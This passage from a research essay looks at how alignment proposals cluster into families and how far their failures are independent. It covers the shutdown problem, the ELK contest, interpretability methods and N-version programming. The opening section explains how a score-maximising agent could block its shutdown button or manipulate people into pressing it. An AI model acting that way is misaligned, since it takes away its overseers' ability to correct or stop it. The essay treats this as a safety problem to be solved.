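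In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) studied an agent that maximises its expected score. It gets its score for doing its job if nobody presses its shutdown button, and a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose, for illustration, that the job is worth 10 points, the button has a 50% chance of being pressed, and the agent can give up 1 point to guarantee either outcome. With a shutdown reward of 4, leaving the button alone is worth 7 on average and blocking it is worth 9, so the agent blocks it. With a reward of 16, leaving it alone is worth 13 and getting somebody to press it is worth 15, so the agent might do something harmful to make people press it.

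Soares and colleagues proved both results in general and noted that a reward exactly matching the value of continuing would remove both incentives in their simple example. Later researchers kept the single utility function and changed other details. In the off-switch game, the agent accepts shutdown because it is unsure what people want. But *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the agent must already be trying to do what people want, itself a hard problem. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) showed that systems that learn people's values may disobey a shutdown command if their designers have specified the possible values wrongly. These proposals share a formalism but face different objections, so grouping them by their mathematics alone would be too coarse.

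Theorems give a firmer basis for grouping attempts. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) proved that a wider class of agents than expected-utility maximisers will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button. He suggested asking of each condition in the theorems whether a useful agent could violate it, and whether that would help.

One of the conditions is that the agent's preferences are complete. Roughly, if an agent with complete preferences does not mind which of two options it gets, any small improvement to one makes it prefer that one. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposed dropping this condition. Its agents would have preferences between possible lives of the same length, but none between lives of different lengths. Suppose X is a short life, Y a long one, and Y+ a better long one. The agent prefers Y+ to Y but has no preference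 between X and either of them. No utility function can represent this, because X would need the same score as both Y and Y+, but Y+ must score higher than Y.

The proposal therefore avoids an obstacle that earlier ones shared, and critics have had to find new objections to it. Some argued that agents with incomplete preferences will make a series of choices that leave them worse off than necessary. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* disputes this with theorems, and Thornley replies that an agent can avoid such losses by making a plan and sticking to it.

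*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a drawback of training agents to be neutral about how long they run. In one example, an agent collects coins in a game that lasts two steps, or five if it presses a button that postpones shutdown. An agent trained to be neutral about length picks between the short and long games at random, however many more coins the long game offers. Thorstad also doubts that the shutdown theorems show as much as people think, because Thornley's result assumes that the agent does not care whether it has tampered with the button. An agent that cared about human requests would violate that assumption once somebody asked it to stop. Thornley had already argued that training an aversion to tampering would be difficult. Whoever is right, a proposal that relies on such an aversion belongs in a different family from one that relies on incomplete preferences.

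The proposal in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) is harder to assign to a family. Nayebi proved that no single reward function can meet all five criteria in *Corrigibility* across a class of situations where the agent can shut itself down or replace its own reward with a higher one, and where the reward function wrongly gives positive scores to some catastrophes. His alternative scores the agent separately on obedience, keeping the off switch usable, truthfulness, caution and usefulness. The agent then adds these scores, weighted so that safety outweighs usefulness. Somebody grouping by formalism might put this with the older proposals because the agent still maximises one weighted sum. Somebody grouping by objection would first need to check whether Nayebi's own theorem applies to that sum.

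### Sparse autoencoders and the return to neurons

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is doing from its activations. Individual neurons often seemed to respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. Each item is a direction in activation space, which researchers hope stands for one concept. The many variants differ in details such as the size of the dictionary or the rule for when an item is active, but they all rely on the model's concepts being directions of this kind, with only a few active at a time.

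In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, a much simpler method, at detecting harmful requests, and moved effort away from autoencoders. A linear probe is trained on labelled examples to find one direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The result is evidence against the idea that an autoencoder, trained without labels, finds the directions that matter for a practical task. Both methods treat a concept as a direction, so the probe's success doesn't count against that shared assumption.

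In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire questioned the reason for using autoencoders at all. Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if positive and negative activations count separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published the following month, found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. If these findings hold more widely, every autoencoder variant was addressing a smaller problem than researchers had thought, whatever its training rule.

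Which attempts belong to the same family here depends on how the analyst words their shared premise. "Concepts are directions" covers autoencoders, probes and single neurons, since a neuron is also a direction, and would put nearly all of this work in one family. "Neurons mix unrelated concepts, so researchers must learn new directions without labels" covers only the autoencoders. This narrower premise better explains why the autoencoder variants all gave disappointing results, because probes and single neurons did not.

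### Proofs that rule out a whole class

The clearest cases of a shared obstacle are the barrier results in complexity theory, which studies how much computation it takes to solve a problem. A barrier result is a proof that no argument of a certain kind can settle a question.

One barrier to resolving P versus NP involves oracles, imaginary devices that answer some fixed type of question in a single step. Many early proofs about what computers can do still worked if every computer in the argument had access to the same oracle. Mathematicians say that such proofs relativize. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay constructed one oracle that makes P equal to NP and another that makes them different. A relativizing proof that P differs from NP would still work with the first oracle, where its conclusion is false, and a relativizing proof that they are equal would have the same problem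 with the second. So no relativizing proof can settle the question.

Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich described a later barrier, natural proofs, in the 1990s. One way to show that P differs from NP is to show that some NP problem needs very large circuits. Many attempts looked for a property that no function with small circuits has. Razborov and Rudich called such a proof natural if most functions have the property and a computer can check for it fairly quickly. They observed that such a property could be used to distinguish truly random functions from the imitations that cryptographers build with small circuits. If strong enough imitations exist, as most cryptographers believe, natural proofs cannot succeed. Unlike the barrier about oracles, this one depends on an unproved belief.

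Barriers meet the test about changes of detail by construction. They also show what an attempt needs in order to fall outside the family. For example, a new approach to P versus NP has to use some fact about computation that can fail when an oracle is added. Thornley's theorems are similarly useful for shutdown, since an attempt might avoid their conclusions by violating any one of their conditions.

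Nothing comparable exists for ELK. The counterexamples from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) describe ways a predictor might work, but nobody has proved that every strategy must fail for some predictor. In a comment under ARC's results, Mark Xu wrote that the problem did not seem to have an easy trick as its solution, but that ARC had not hit anything like a core obstruction. Grouping attempts by counterexample is still useful, but the groups are provisional, unlike the class of relativizing proofs.

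### Do most alignment plans miss the same hard part?

The largest proposed family of attempts would contain most of the field. Soares argued in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022) that current research neglects what he called the sharp left turn, the point at which an AI system's capabilities start to generalise far beyond its training. He expects alignment not to generalise equally well, so the methods that had kept the system aligned would stop working. People who share this worry often compare it with human evolution, in which the sex drive was good at spreading genes until people became clever enough to invent contraception.

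If Soares is right, many otherwise different plans depend on the same premise, that alignment achieved before the jump in capabilities will last through it. He also applied the argument to ELK, expecting a reporter's abilities to collapse just as the predictor's took off. But he thought some research proposals had promise, so even in his view the field is not all one family.

One reply from the ELK side was that this objection amounted to saying that ARC might fail to solve ELK, without explaining why ELK is hard. ARC was already aiming for a method that works however far developers scale up their models, so a reporter that collapsed would be a failed solution. The reply is partly fair, because Soares had described a way that a reporter could fail, whereas ARC's counterexamples specify a predictor and then a dishonest reporter that would pass training. But ARC's method also allows a strategy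 to fail because of a situation nobody has yet described, so Soares's objection may be correct even though it is too vague to use for grouping attempts.

Others doubt that the jump will happen, or that it will happen quickly. If capabilities grow gradually enough for researchers to test each model before building the next, they can repair methods that fail. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (2022), by Thomas and Eli, shows how much opinions differ even among people who take the worry seriously. Thomas gave about a 70% chance that capabilities would jump too fast for regular tests of dangerous behaviour to help.

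Their overview also shows how the same field can look varied or uniform, depending on how its approaches are grouped. It lists approaches by the problem each one focuses on, from deception to suffering risks, but some of them face similar objections. The company Aligned AI wanted to find every goal that fits an AI's training data and then pick a safe one. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an AI defers to a person because only the person knows the goal. Thomas raises much the same objection to both, that knowing the right goal does not tell anyone how to get a neural network to pursue it.

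They also say that all eleven proposals in an earlier overview by Evan Hubinger rely on interpretability to deal with deception. Thomas expects interpretability to get harder as models get bigger, and if he is right, all eleven share that weakness. He says an example of networks becoming easier to interpret as they grow would change his mind. This objection is easier to use than Soares's because it can be checked.

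### Grouping too coarsely or too finely

Grouping too coarsely usually starts with an objection that is too general. "It might not work on a superintelligence" applies to every alignment proposal, including any that would work. An objection that also applies to a successful solution cannot explain why other attempts failed, and grouping by it would reduce any record to a single attempt. An objection can be tested by describing, even roughly, an attempt that would escape it. For example, Thornley's proposal of incomplete preferences escapes the shutdown theorems. If nobody can describe such an attempt, either the problem is unsolvable or the objection needs to be more specific.

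Grouping attempts too finely treats each repair as a new idea. One proposal may fail because the reporter can hide a code in its wording, and another because the reporter can hide a code in facts about the moon. Their recorded counterexamples differ, but both proposals reward the reporter for being informative. ARC faced this problem when it judged proposals for reporters that choose which activations to read. The counterexample to these proposals had an identical structure to one in ARC's original report but was not technically the same, and ARC was unsure whether they deserved a prize.

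Even when the families are clear, people disagree about where an attempt belongs. The entrant who argued with ARC over training a model to reconstruct the predictor's internal state thought ARC had rejected the idea as one that rewards varied answers. ARC replied that it had classed the idea as making the reporter useful to another AI. The entrant objected that the proposal gave the reporter no reason to hide information, so the steganography counterexample did not apply. ARC then reconsidered the proposal as it understood it and described a model that first imagines the world as a person would and then guesses the remaining activations at random. This takes less computation than honest translation if simulating a person takes little computation, so the new counterexample placed the proposal in a family that neither side had named at the start. The entrant disputed this counterexample too.

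A simple safeguard is to have two people sort the attempts independently, then compare the results. Both should work from the original proposals and the same definition of a family, without a ready-made list of categories. Ideally they should come from different institutions, since colleagues may share a blind spot and miss the same family.

Suppose two people sort ten proposals into families. One makes groups of four, three, two and one. The other makes the same groups, except that they move one proposal from the group of three to the group of two. Ten proposals make 45 pairs, and the sorters agree on whether to put the pair together for 41 of them, or 91%. Most of those are pairs that both sorters kept apart, which is easy to agree on when there are several groups. Of the 12 pairs that at least one sorter put together, they agree on 8, or 67%, which is a better measure of how far they agree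 about the families.

When two sorters disagree about where a proposal belongs, they should discuss it and record why each of them placed it where they did. If the proposal combines two ideas, as many of the ELK entries on activations did, it can count partly towards each family. If they still disagree, the analyst can keep both sortings and check whether the choice between them changes the final estimate.

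## Tracing shared authors, institutions and sources

Sorting attempts by the objection that defeats them works only after somebody has found the objection. Attempts can also share a flaw that nobody has noticed, and their history may give some warning of it. Five proposals from one supervisor's students probably have something in common, even if no critic can yet say what. Tracing an attempt's origins means finding out where its ideas came from: who trained the authors, who paid them, which text they read first, and whose drafts and comments they saw.

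### Galton's problem

In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs in some 350 societies to the Anthropological Institute in London. He found that rules requiring a husband and his wife's parents to avoid each other occurred more often than chance would predict where the couple lived with her family, and he concluded that the two customs were causally connected. The statistician Francis Galton asked how far the societies were independent of one another. If several had inherited or copied both customs from a single source, the customs would occur together in all of them even if neither had caused the other. Anthropologists now call this Galton's problem.

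Suppose twenty neighbouring societies have the same two customs because they descend from one society that had both. Counting them gives twenty cases, but the customs came together only once. Twenty research proposals that descend from one forum post raise the same counting problem, except that they may have inherited a mistake.

The usual remedy is to draw a family tree and count changes along its branches, not the societies at the tips. In 1985 the biologist Joseph Felsenstein published a method of this kind for comparing species. Two closely related species share most of their history, so he used only the difference between them, which arose after they separated. Research attempts can be compared in a similar way, by what each added after it split from related attempts. If an attempt changed only the wording, its failure is hardly new evidence.

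### A tree of five proposals

The table lists four kinds of link that an analyst can look for.

| Link | Where to find it | What it tends to pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher to student | theses, CVs, lists of a programme's alumni | methods, and a sense of which problems matter |
| Funder to researcher | grant announcements | the chance to do the project at all, sometimes its aims |
| First text read | citations, reading lists, contest rules | the statement of the problem and its vocabulary |
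| Draft or comment | acknowledgements, comment threads | one particular idea or objection |

A link counts only if the source came first and the author saw it. Unlike a species, an idea can descend from several others, so the links often form a network rather than a tree. When a proposal combines two sources, it helps to first draw the link to the one that supplied the premise most likely to be false.

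Suppose five people, A to E, each propose a solution to the same problem after reading the same report. A takes a premise about how models store knowledge from a supervisor. B, a former student of that supervisor, uses the same premise. C comments on B's draft and then writes a variant of it. D and E know only the report, and their ideas are unrelated, although the same foundation funds them both. The tree has the report at its root and three branches. One branch leads through the supervisor's premise to A, B and C, and the other two lead to D and E. The foundation doesn't need a branch because it gave D and E no ideas.

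To turn the tree into a number, the analyst has to estimate how likely each inherited premise is to hold. The figures here are illustrative and assume that the problem is solvable. The report's description of the problem has a 50% chance of leaving room for a solution. If it does, the supervisor's premise has a 20% chance of being true, and if that premise is true, each proposal built on it has a 50% chance of working. D and E each have a 10% chance of working if the description leaves room for a solution. Every proposal therefore has a 5% chance of success overall.

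If the report's description is sound, A, B and C all fail with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5³, or 0.825, and D and E both fail with probability 0.81, so all five fail with probability 0.825 × 0.81, or about 0.67. If the description is unsound, all five fail. The overall chance that all five fail is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.67, or about 0.83, compared with 0.77 for five independent proposals. The five failures provide about as much evidence as three and a half independent ones.

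If A, B and C instead differ only in details, so that all of them work or none does, the five failures in the same tree count as about 2.8 independent ones. A family tree shows where to look for shared premises, but the number depends on which premises the attempts inherited.

### Who read what in the ELK contest

Entries to the contest on eliciting latent knowledge had an unusually clear common source. In its announcement, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) referred entrants to its report for the full problem and several example strategies. ARC described working on the worst case as a good way to "get into ARC's headspace". It also invited people to email rough outlines and offered to say whether their ideas might qualify. One commenter posted two short proposals that they had already sent to ARC, which thought its existing counterexamples probably covered them.

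Common reading may explain why the proposals resembled one another more than ARC had expected, but the problem may also have a few natural first ideas that anyone would reach. ARC credited one strategy, predicting what hypothetical extra sensors would record, both to an entrant's written proposal and to someone who had suggested it privately along with a counterexample. ARC could have separated the two causes by giving some entrants the problem without the example strategies, then checking whether their proposals were less alike.

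The best-documented link in the contest is known because one prizewinner disclosed it. David Dalrymple wanted a quarter of his prize ($5,000) to go to Scott Viteri for an earlier comment. In a comment under the Alignment Research Center (ARC) announcement of the first winners, he wrote that he believed ARC had made the transfer. Viteri also won $10,000 for his own proposal, so an analyst who knew only the names would have counted two unconnected winners.

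Viteri's comment also affected later entrants, because it helped to produce Dalrymple's proposal. ARC added counterexamples to that proposal, and to three other early ones, to the list that all later entrants had to address. Dalrymple's estimate that the comment had doubled his chance of having the idea is also useful, because it measures the strength of a link. An analyst can ask other authors how likely they would have been to think of an idea without a particular source.

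There are other connections in the lists from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Two of the early winners, Ramana Kumar and John Maxwell, appear again in the final results under the same strategy, which is to make the reporter useful to another AI. Holden Karnofsky appears under two strategies. He was on ARC's board, so he was ineligible for the $15,000 that ARC would otherwise have awarded him in the first round. These links are weak, since serving on a board doesn't mean someone got their ideas from the organisation, but they connect entries that look separate in a count of strategies.

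### Who writes and who pays

Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) made an early map of the wider field in *Understanding AI alignment research*. They collected 707 research papers and 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a website where many alignment researchers publish. A language model turned each title and abstract into a list of numbers, with similar lists for articles on similar subjects. A standard algorithm then sorted the articles into five clusters, which Kirchner and colleagues labelled agent alignment, alignment foundations, tool alignment, AI governance and value alignment.

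The algorithm did not use authors' names, but different people dominated different clusters. The five most prolific authors on alignment foundations wrote up to 444 of its 988 articles, or 45%. In tool alignment, which covers systems such as language models, the top five wrote at most 75 of 593, or 13%. These are upper limits because an article by two of the five counts twice. Stuart Armstrong is among the top five in four of the clusters, and Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the ELK report, is in two. Treating the five clusters as five independent lines of work would therefore count some people several times.

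Clusters are also a rough guide to ideas. The algorithm returns as many groups as the analyst requests, and Kirchner and colleagues chose five partly by how well each number fitted the data. Articles that use similar words may rest on different premises. But the map does support Kirchner and colleagues' claim that the field began with the foundations cluster, whose articles tend to be the oldest.

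Recording who has written papers with whom is the most obvious way to trace links between researchers, but it would miss many links in alignment. Kirchner and colleagues found that most Alignment Forum posts have a single author or a small team of authors, perhaps partly because the site did not let all its users list co-authors until 2019. Dalrymple and Viteri were connected through a comment, so a co-author network would not include their link.

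A more recent source, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, is the third in a yearly series and a project of the research firm Arb. It organises about 700 links by research agenda, and its compilers spent around two hours on each entry. They group work into an agenda because of similar methods, similar aims, or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". Because these agendas are partly groups of people, their number isn't a count of distinct ideas.

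The agendas also overlap and vary widely in size. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025), a page on the companion website, estimates that between 2 and 20 people work full-time on using weaker models to supervise stronger ones. It names David D. Baek, among others, and Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) also names him. The review estimates that more than 500 people work on "iterative alignment", the routine adjustment of models' outputs by the companies that make them. A simple count gives each of these agendas the same weight.

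Anyone who uses such a review to build a tree needs to check the entries. A commenter from AE Studio, a company the review covers, reported that the titles of the company's three listed outputs seemed to be made up, though the links were correct, and that a listed critique of its work did not exist. Errors like these could add nonexistent attempts to the record.

Projects with no authors in common can still share a funder. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, paid for the review and gave $160 million to Resolution, the nonprofit with the portfolio of alignment bets. Suppose one funder pays for 60% of a field's projects and four others pay for 10% each. Two projects picked at random then have the same main funder 40% of the time.

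A shared funder is usually weaker evidence of a shared mistake than a shared supervisor is, because the funder may have chosen the projects for being different. Funders have more influence over which ideas people never try. An idea that doesn't appeal to the main funder may be missing from the record because nobody worked on it long enough to fail. A change in the funder's priorities can also end several projects at once, which someone counting carelessly would record as several refuted ideas.

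### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

So far I have assumed that attempts with separate histories fail independently. Software engineers once relied on a similar assumption in N-version programming. Several teams write programs to the same specification without contact with each other, and a system runs all the programs and uses the majority's output. If the programs fail independently, the majority will very rarely be wrong. Swedish railway engineers used a two-program version to control signals, and the lights turned red if the programs disagreed.

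In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with one another, and reused a problem from an earlier experiment so that they could remove ambiguities from the specification. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set could have filtered out the same mistakes from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared their answers with those of another program that they had good reason to trust.

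Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was correct on 99% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the failures had been independent, at least two programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The post also describes a 2026 repetition in which programs written by AI coding agents failed together far more often than they would have if the failures were independent.

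Writing the programs at distant universities did not prevent shared failures either. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from Irvine failed on all of them. The expected number of joint failures by chance for that pair was 0.3. In the preliminary analysis, every fault shared by several programs appeared in programs from both universities.

Some of the mistakes were ones anybody might make. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which fails when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one student checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs.

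### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

The standard explanation is that some inputs are hard for everyone. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, developed a probability model of such coincident errors. Write θ(x) for the proportion of all the programs that teams might write that fail on input x. A program picked at random fails on a random input with probability E[θ], the average of θ over all inputs. Two programs picked separately both fail with probability E[θ²], and:

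E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The first term is the rate at which two programs would fail together if their failures were independent overall. The second is the variance of θ, which is above zero whenever some inputs are harder than others. Suppose half of all programs fail on the hardest 1% of inputs and none fail on the rest. On average, a program then fails on 0.5% of inputs. If failures were independent overall, two programs would fail together on 25 inputs in a million, but they fail together on 2,500. This happens even though the teams have no contact and the programs fail independently on any given input.

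The same reasoning applies to research if we replace inputs with problems. The formula for a failed record assumes that attempts are conditionally independent given a known chance of success p. But nobody knows p, and a problem that is harder than people think is harder for every team. Suppose, for illustration, that twenty teams work separately on a problem, and p is equally likely to be 1% or 9%, so it still averages 5%. The chance that all twenty fail is the average of 0.99^20 and 0.91^20, which is 0.48, compared with 0.36 when p is certainly 5%. After twenty failures, confidence that the problem is solvable falls from 0.50 to 0.33 instead of 0.26. The teams have no ancestors in common, so a family tree would not reveal this dependence.

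Separate teams can also fail together because they work from the same specification. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes a project with teams in England, Norway and Finland where the programmers were good and every fault found in testing came from gaps and ambiguities in the specification. The three teams interpreted these differently, so five faults affected only one program and two affected a pair. ARC's report was the specification for ELK entrants, so any mistake in how it described the problem could affect all of their proposals, however original.

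### The argument over the experiment

The main critic was Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a pioneer of N-version programming, joined by several former students. They said Knight and Leveson had measured "their casual programming process", with students working alone on a class assignment. They also argued that the acceptance tests were too small, that the problem was too short to allow much diversity, and that careful methods at UCLA had given different results.

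About five years after the experiment, Knight and Leveson answered each point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The newer UCLA study could not contradict their result because it had counted faults in the code without testing whether the programs failed independently. Its specification was longer because it prescribed the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. A participant with over ten years of professional experience had made faults whose failures coincided with those of a student with none. A NASA study of 20 programs, with one of the critics on the team, had reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson.

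I think the reply is right on the narrow point, because nobody had shown independence anywhere. The critics had a better case on whether care can reduce the problem. Bishop reports that a later experiment, with stricter rules for handling questions about the specification, found only two similar faults among twelve programs, and neither affected more than two programs. Knight and Leveson found eight similar faults among 27 programs, and some affected four programs. Even so, in the later experiment, voting among three programs reduced the failure rate of a single program by a factor of only about 13, or 58 with a further mechanism for correcting errors. In Knight and Leveson's data, voting cut the average failure rate from 0.0007 to 0.00004, a factor of about 17. Independent failures would have cut it to roughly 0.000001.

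Bishop also raises a technical objection that the critics had missed. Suppose a program answers yes if any of several conditions holds. A mistake about one condition makes no difference when another holds, so unrelated mistakes in two programs tend to show up on the same inputs, those where no other condition holds. The anti-missile problem contained many steps like this. Bishop calculated that they could multiply joint failures by ten or a hundred, enough to explain the tenfold excess, and thought the problem might be close to a worst case. But the NASA programs had few such steps, and a vote among three of them still failed about a quarter as often as a single program.

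Outside this one problem, the size of the effect is uncertain. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that for software that must almost never fail, neither experiments nor informal arguments could justify assuming independence. The evidence is thinner still in alignment research. Knight and Leveson could compare programs on a million inputs, whereas a failed research attempt provides a single result. If every attempt failed, the record cannot show how closely their chances of success were linked.

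Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes that every team draws from the same pool of possible programs, so the same inputs are hard for all of them. Bishop describes a later, more hopeful refinement in which teams use different methods and find different inputs hard. Two such teams can fail together less often than independent teams would. If this carries over to research, an attempt by someone with different training is worth more than another attempt by someone with the usual training, even if both are equally likely to succeed.

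### Looking for outsiders

In 2022 Conjecture, an AI safety company, tried to recruit researchers with their own, radically different agendas through an incubator called Refine. Five people took part for about three months. Specialists often steer newcomers towards their own programmes, so Refine used generalist mentoring, with feedback from someone who hoped to see the merits and flaws of almost any approach.

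In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), the organiser scored the programme 0 out of 5 on that aim. Two participants had their own research bets, but these were not radically different from established ones, and a third was still working one out. One had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one felt unready to work on alignment directly. Participants published around 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, and all said they would highly recommend the programme.

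The organiser blamed the result partly on recruitment. Refine had advertised on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, among whom interest in AI risk was already common, so the applicants were alike in many ways. The organiser thought that reaching, say, a linguist or a sociologist would have needed more targeted outreach. Another training programme, PIBBSS, had a more varied group but still struggled to attract social scientists.

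Mentoring may also have made the participants more alike. They spent much of the programme discussing two concepts, "Unbounded Atomic Optimization" and "Epistemological Vigilance", and the organiser later described their own contribution as idiosyncratic ideas that they could share in other ways. Using a single mentor avoided separate specialist influences, but it meant that the same person influenced all five participants. The score of 0 out of 5 is therefore closer to one failed test of Refine's design than to five failures to produce an original researcher. It also came only a few weeks after the programme ended, which is early to judge whether somebody will develop a new agenda.

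Conjecture did not run a second cohort of Refine. Properly pursuing the programme's original goal would have taken more effort, and SERI MATS, a larger training programme, was already producing conceptual researchers and seemed open to some of Refine's ideas. The organiser also came to doubt the goal, because training people to find new directions leaves others to answer the hard question of what would solve alignment. They preferred to work on that question with their own team.

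The UK AI Security Institute took a different approach with the Alignment Project, an international fund announced in July 2025. It offers grants to researchers in fields such as complexity theory, game theory and cognitive science, so it can reach people who don't read alignment forums. Their training gives them methods that most alignment researchers lack, and by Bishop's argument their attempts may fail in different places.

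Applicants to the Alignment Project start from a research agenda the Institute published, much as ELK entrants started from ARC's report. A complexity theorist who accepts the Institute's description of a problem inherits any mistake in it. The Institute could find out how much this matters by asking some applicants to describe the problem in their own terms before they read the agenda, and comparing their proposals with the rest.

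## Measuring how many distinct ideas there are

Sorting attempts into families and tracing their history produces a list of groups and links. Several formulas turn such a list into a number, and their results can differ by a factor of ten because they measure different things.

In an invented example, twenty failed proposals fall into five families of ten, five, three, one and one.

### Counting families by their size

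The plain count of ideas tried at least once is 5, but it gives a family with one hasty proposal as much weight as the family of ten. *Entropy and Diversity* (Leinster, 2020), a mathematician's book on measuring variety, gives an extreme example from ecology. There are eight species of great ape, but 99.99% of all great apes are human, so there is effectively only one species.

An effective number of families corrects for this by finding how many equal-sized families would be as varied as the real ones. One version uses the chance that two proposals picked at random from the twenty, with repeats allowed, belong to the same family. The families' shares are 0.5, 0.25, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.05, so this chance is the sum of their squares, 0.34. With n equal families the chance would be 1/n, so the effective number is 1/0.34, or about 2.9. Political scientists count the parties in a parliament in the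 same way.

Another version uses Shannon entropy, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions it takes, on average, to find out which family a random proposal belongs to. Asking first about the family of ten settles the matter half the time, and the best sequence of questions takes 1.85 on average. The entropy itself is 1.84, slightly lower because it does not require whole questions. To turn entropy into a count, write p for each family's share and take the exponential:

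effective number of families = exp(−Σ p ln p)

For the example this is exp(1.28), or 3.6.

All three counts belong to a series that ecologists call the Hill numbers. The plain count has order 0, the entropy count order 1 and the inverse of the summed squares order 2. Higher orders give less weight to small families, and at the top of the series the count depends only on the largest share, which makes it 1/0.5, or 2. Leinster writes of these choices that "No single viewpoint is right or wrong". The plain count is more useful to someone worried that a field has overlooked an idea, while the higher orders show how far effort has concentrated on a few ideas.

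*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) applies entropy to types of research idea and divides it by its maximum to give a score from 0 to 1. The example scores 0.79.

These counts treat proposals in the same family as copies and proposals in different families as unrelated. Real proposals are seldom either.

### The effective sample size

Patients at the same medical practice tend to resemble one another, so a survey of twenty patients from five practices provides less information than a survey of one patient from each of twenty practices. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* explains that the effective sample size is close to the number of patients when patients at the same practice are no more alike than patients at different practices, and approaches the number of practices when they are very alike.

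The formula, which people usually credit to the survey statistician Leslie Kish, follows from the variance of an average. Suppose n outcomes each have variance σ², and every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of their sum is n variances of σ² plus n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², since each pair counts twice. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

An average of m independent outcomes has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent outcomes that would be equally precise:

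effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it. The table shows how quickly that ceiling takes over.

| Correlation | 5 attempts | 20 attempts | 197 attempts | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.8 | 16.8 | 66.6 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 4.2 | 10.3 | 18.2 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

If the 197 entries to the ELK contest had a correlation of 0.2 with one another, they would count as 4.9 independent attempts, and another thousand entries like them would add less than 0.1.

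*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) studied how to combine estimates from experts or other sources whose errors are correlated. It found that such sources are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limits "tend to be remarkably low". *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (Morrison and Schmittlein, 1991) describes what one more correlated expert adds as "usually very little". *On the Wisdom of Crowds* (2025) found that averaging more forecasts from professional economic forecasters also helps less and less, and showed that a single correlation explains how quickly the gains shrink.

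Researchers can measure ρ directly when many people or models answer the same questions. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine language models to label the logical relation between pairs of sentences and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Five of them were equivalent to 1.96, and adding more similar models could not raise the number above 2.6. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found a lower correlation of 0.21 in a different panel of ten judges, which was equivalent to 3.5 independent judges.

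The invented record needs two correlations, because proposals in the same family should be more alike than proposals in different ones. The twenty proposals make 190 pairs, 58 within a family and 132 between families. If ρ is 0.6 within families and 0.1 between them, the average correlation is 0.253, and the effective sample size is 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.253), or 3.4. If ρ were 1 within families and 0 between them, the effective sample size would be 2.9, the same as the inverse-squares count.

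The ceiling depends on the number of families. With these correlations, five families of equal size are worth at most 5.0 independent attempts, however many proposals each contains. Ten equal families are worth at most 6.7. As the number of families grows, the ceiling approaches 10, the limit set by the correlation between families.

### What a lone proposal adds

Suppose ten more proposals join the family of ten and also fail. The effective sample size falls from 3.4 to 2.8, although thirty failures cannot contain less information than the first twenty. The formula describes a simple average that weights every proposal equally, so the new proposals move the average further towards one idea. The inverse-squares count also falls, from 2.9 to 2.1.

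A weighted average avoids the problem. The most precise weighting gives each lone proposal six times the weight of a member of the family of ten. With this weighting, the original record counts as 4.25 independent attempts, and adding the ten newcomers raises this to 4.27. Removing the two lone proposals from the original record lowers its count to 3.4, but removing two members of the family of ten only lowers it to 4.2. Each lone proposal is only 5% of the original record, but the small families may be its most independent part.

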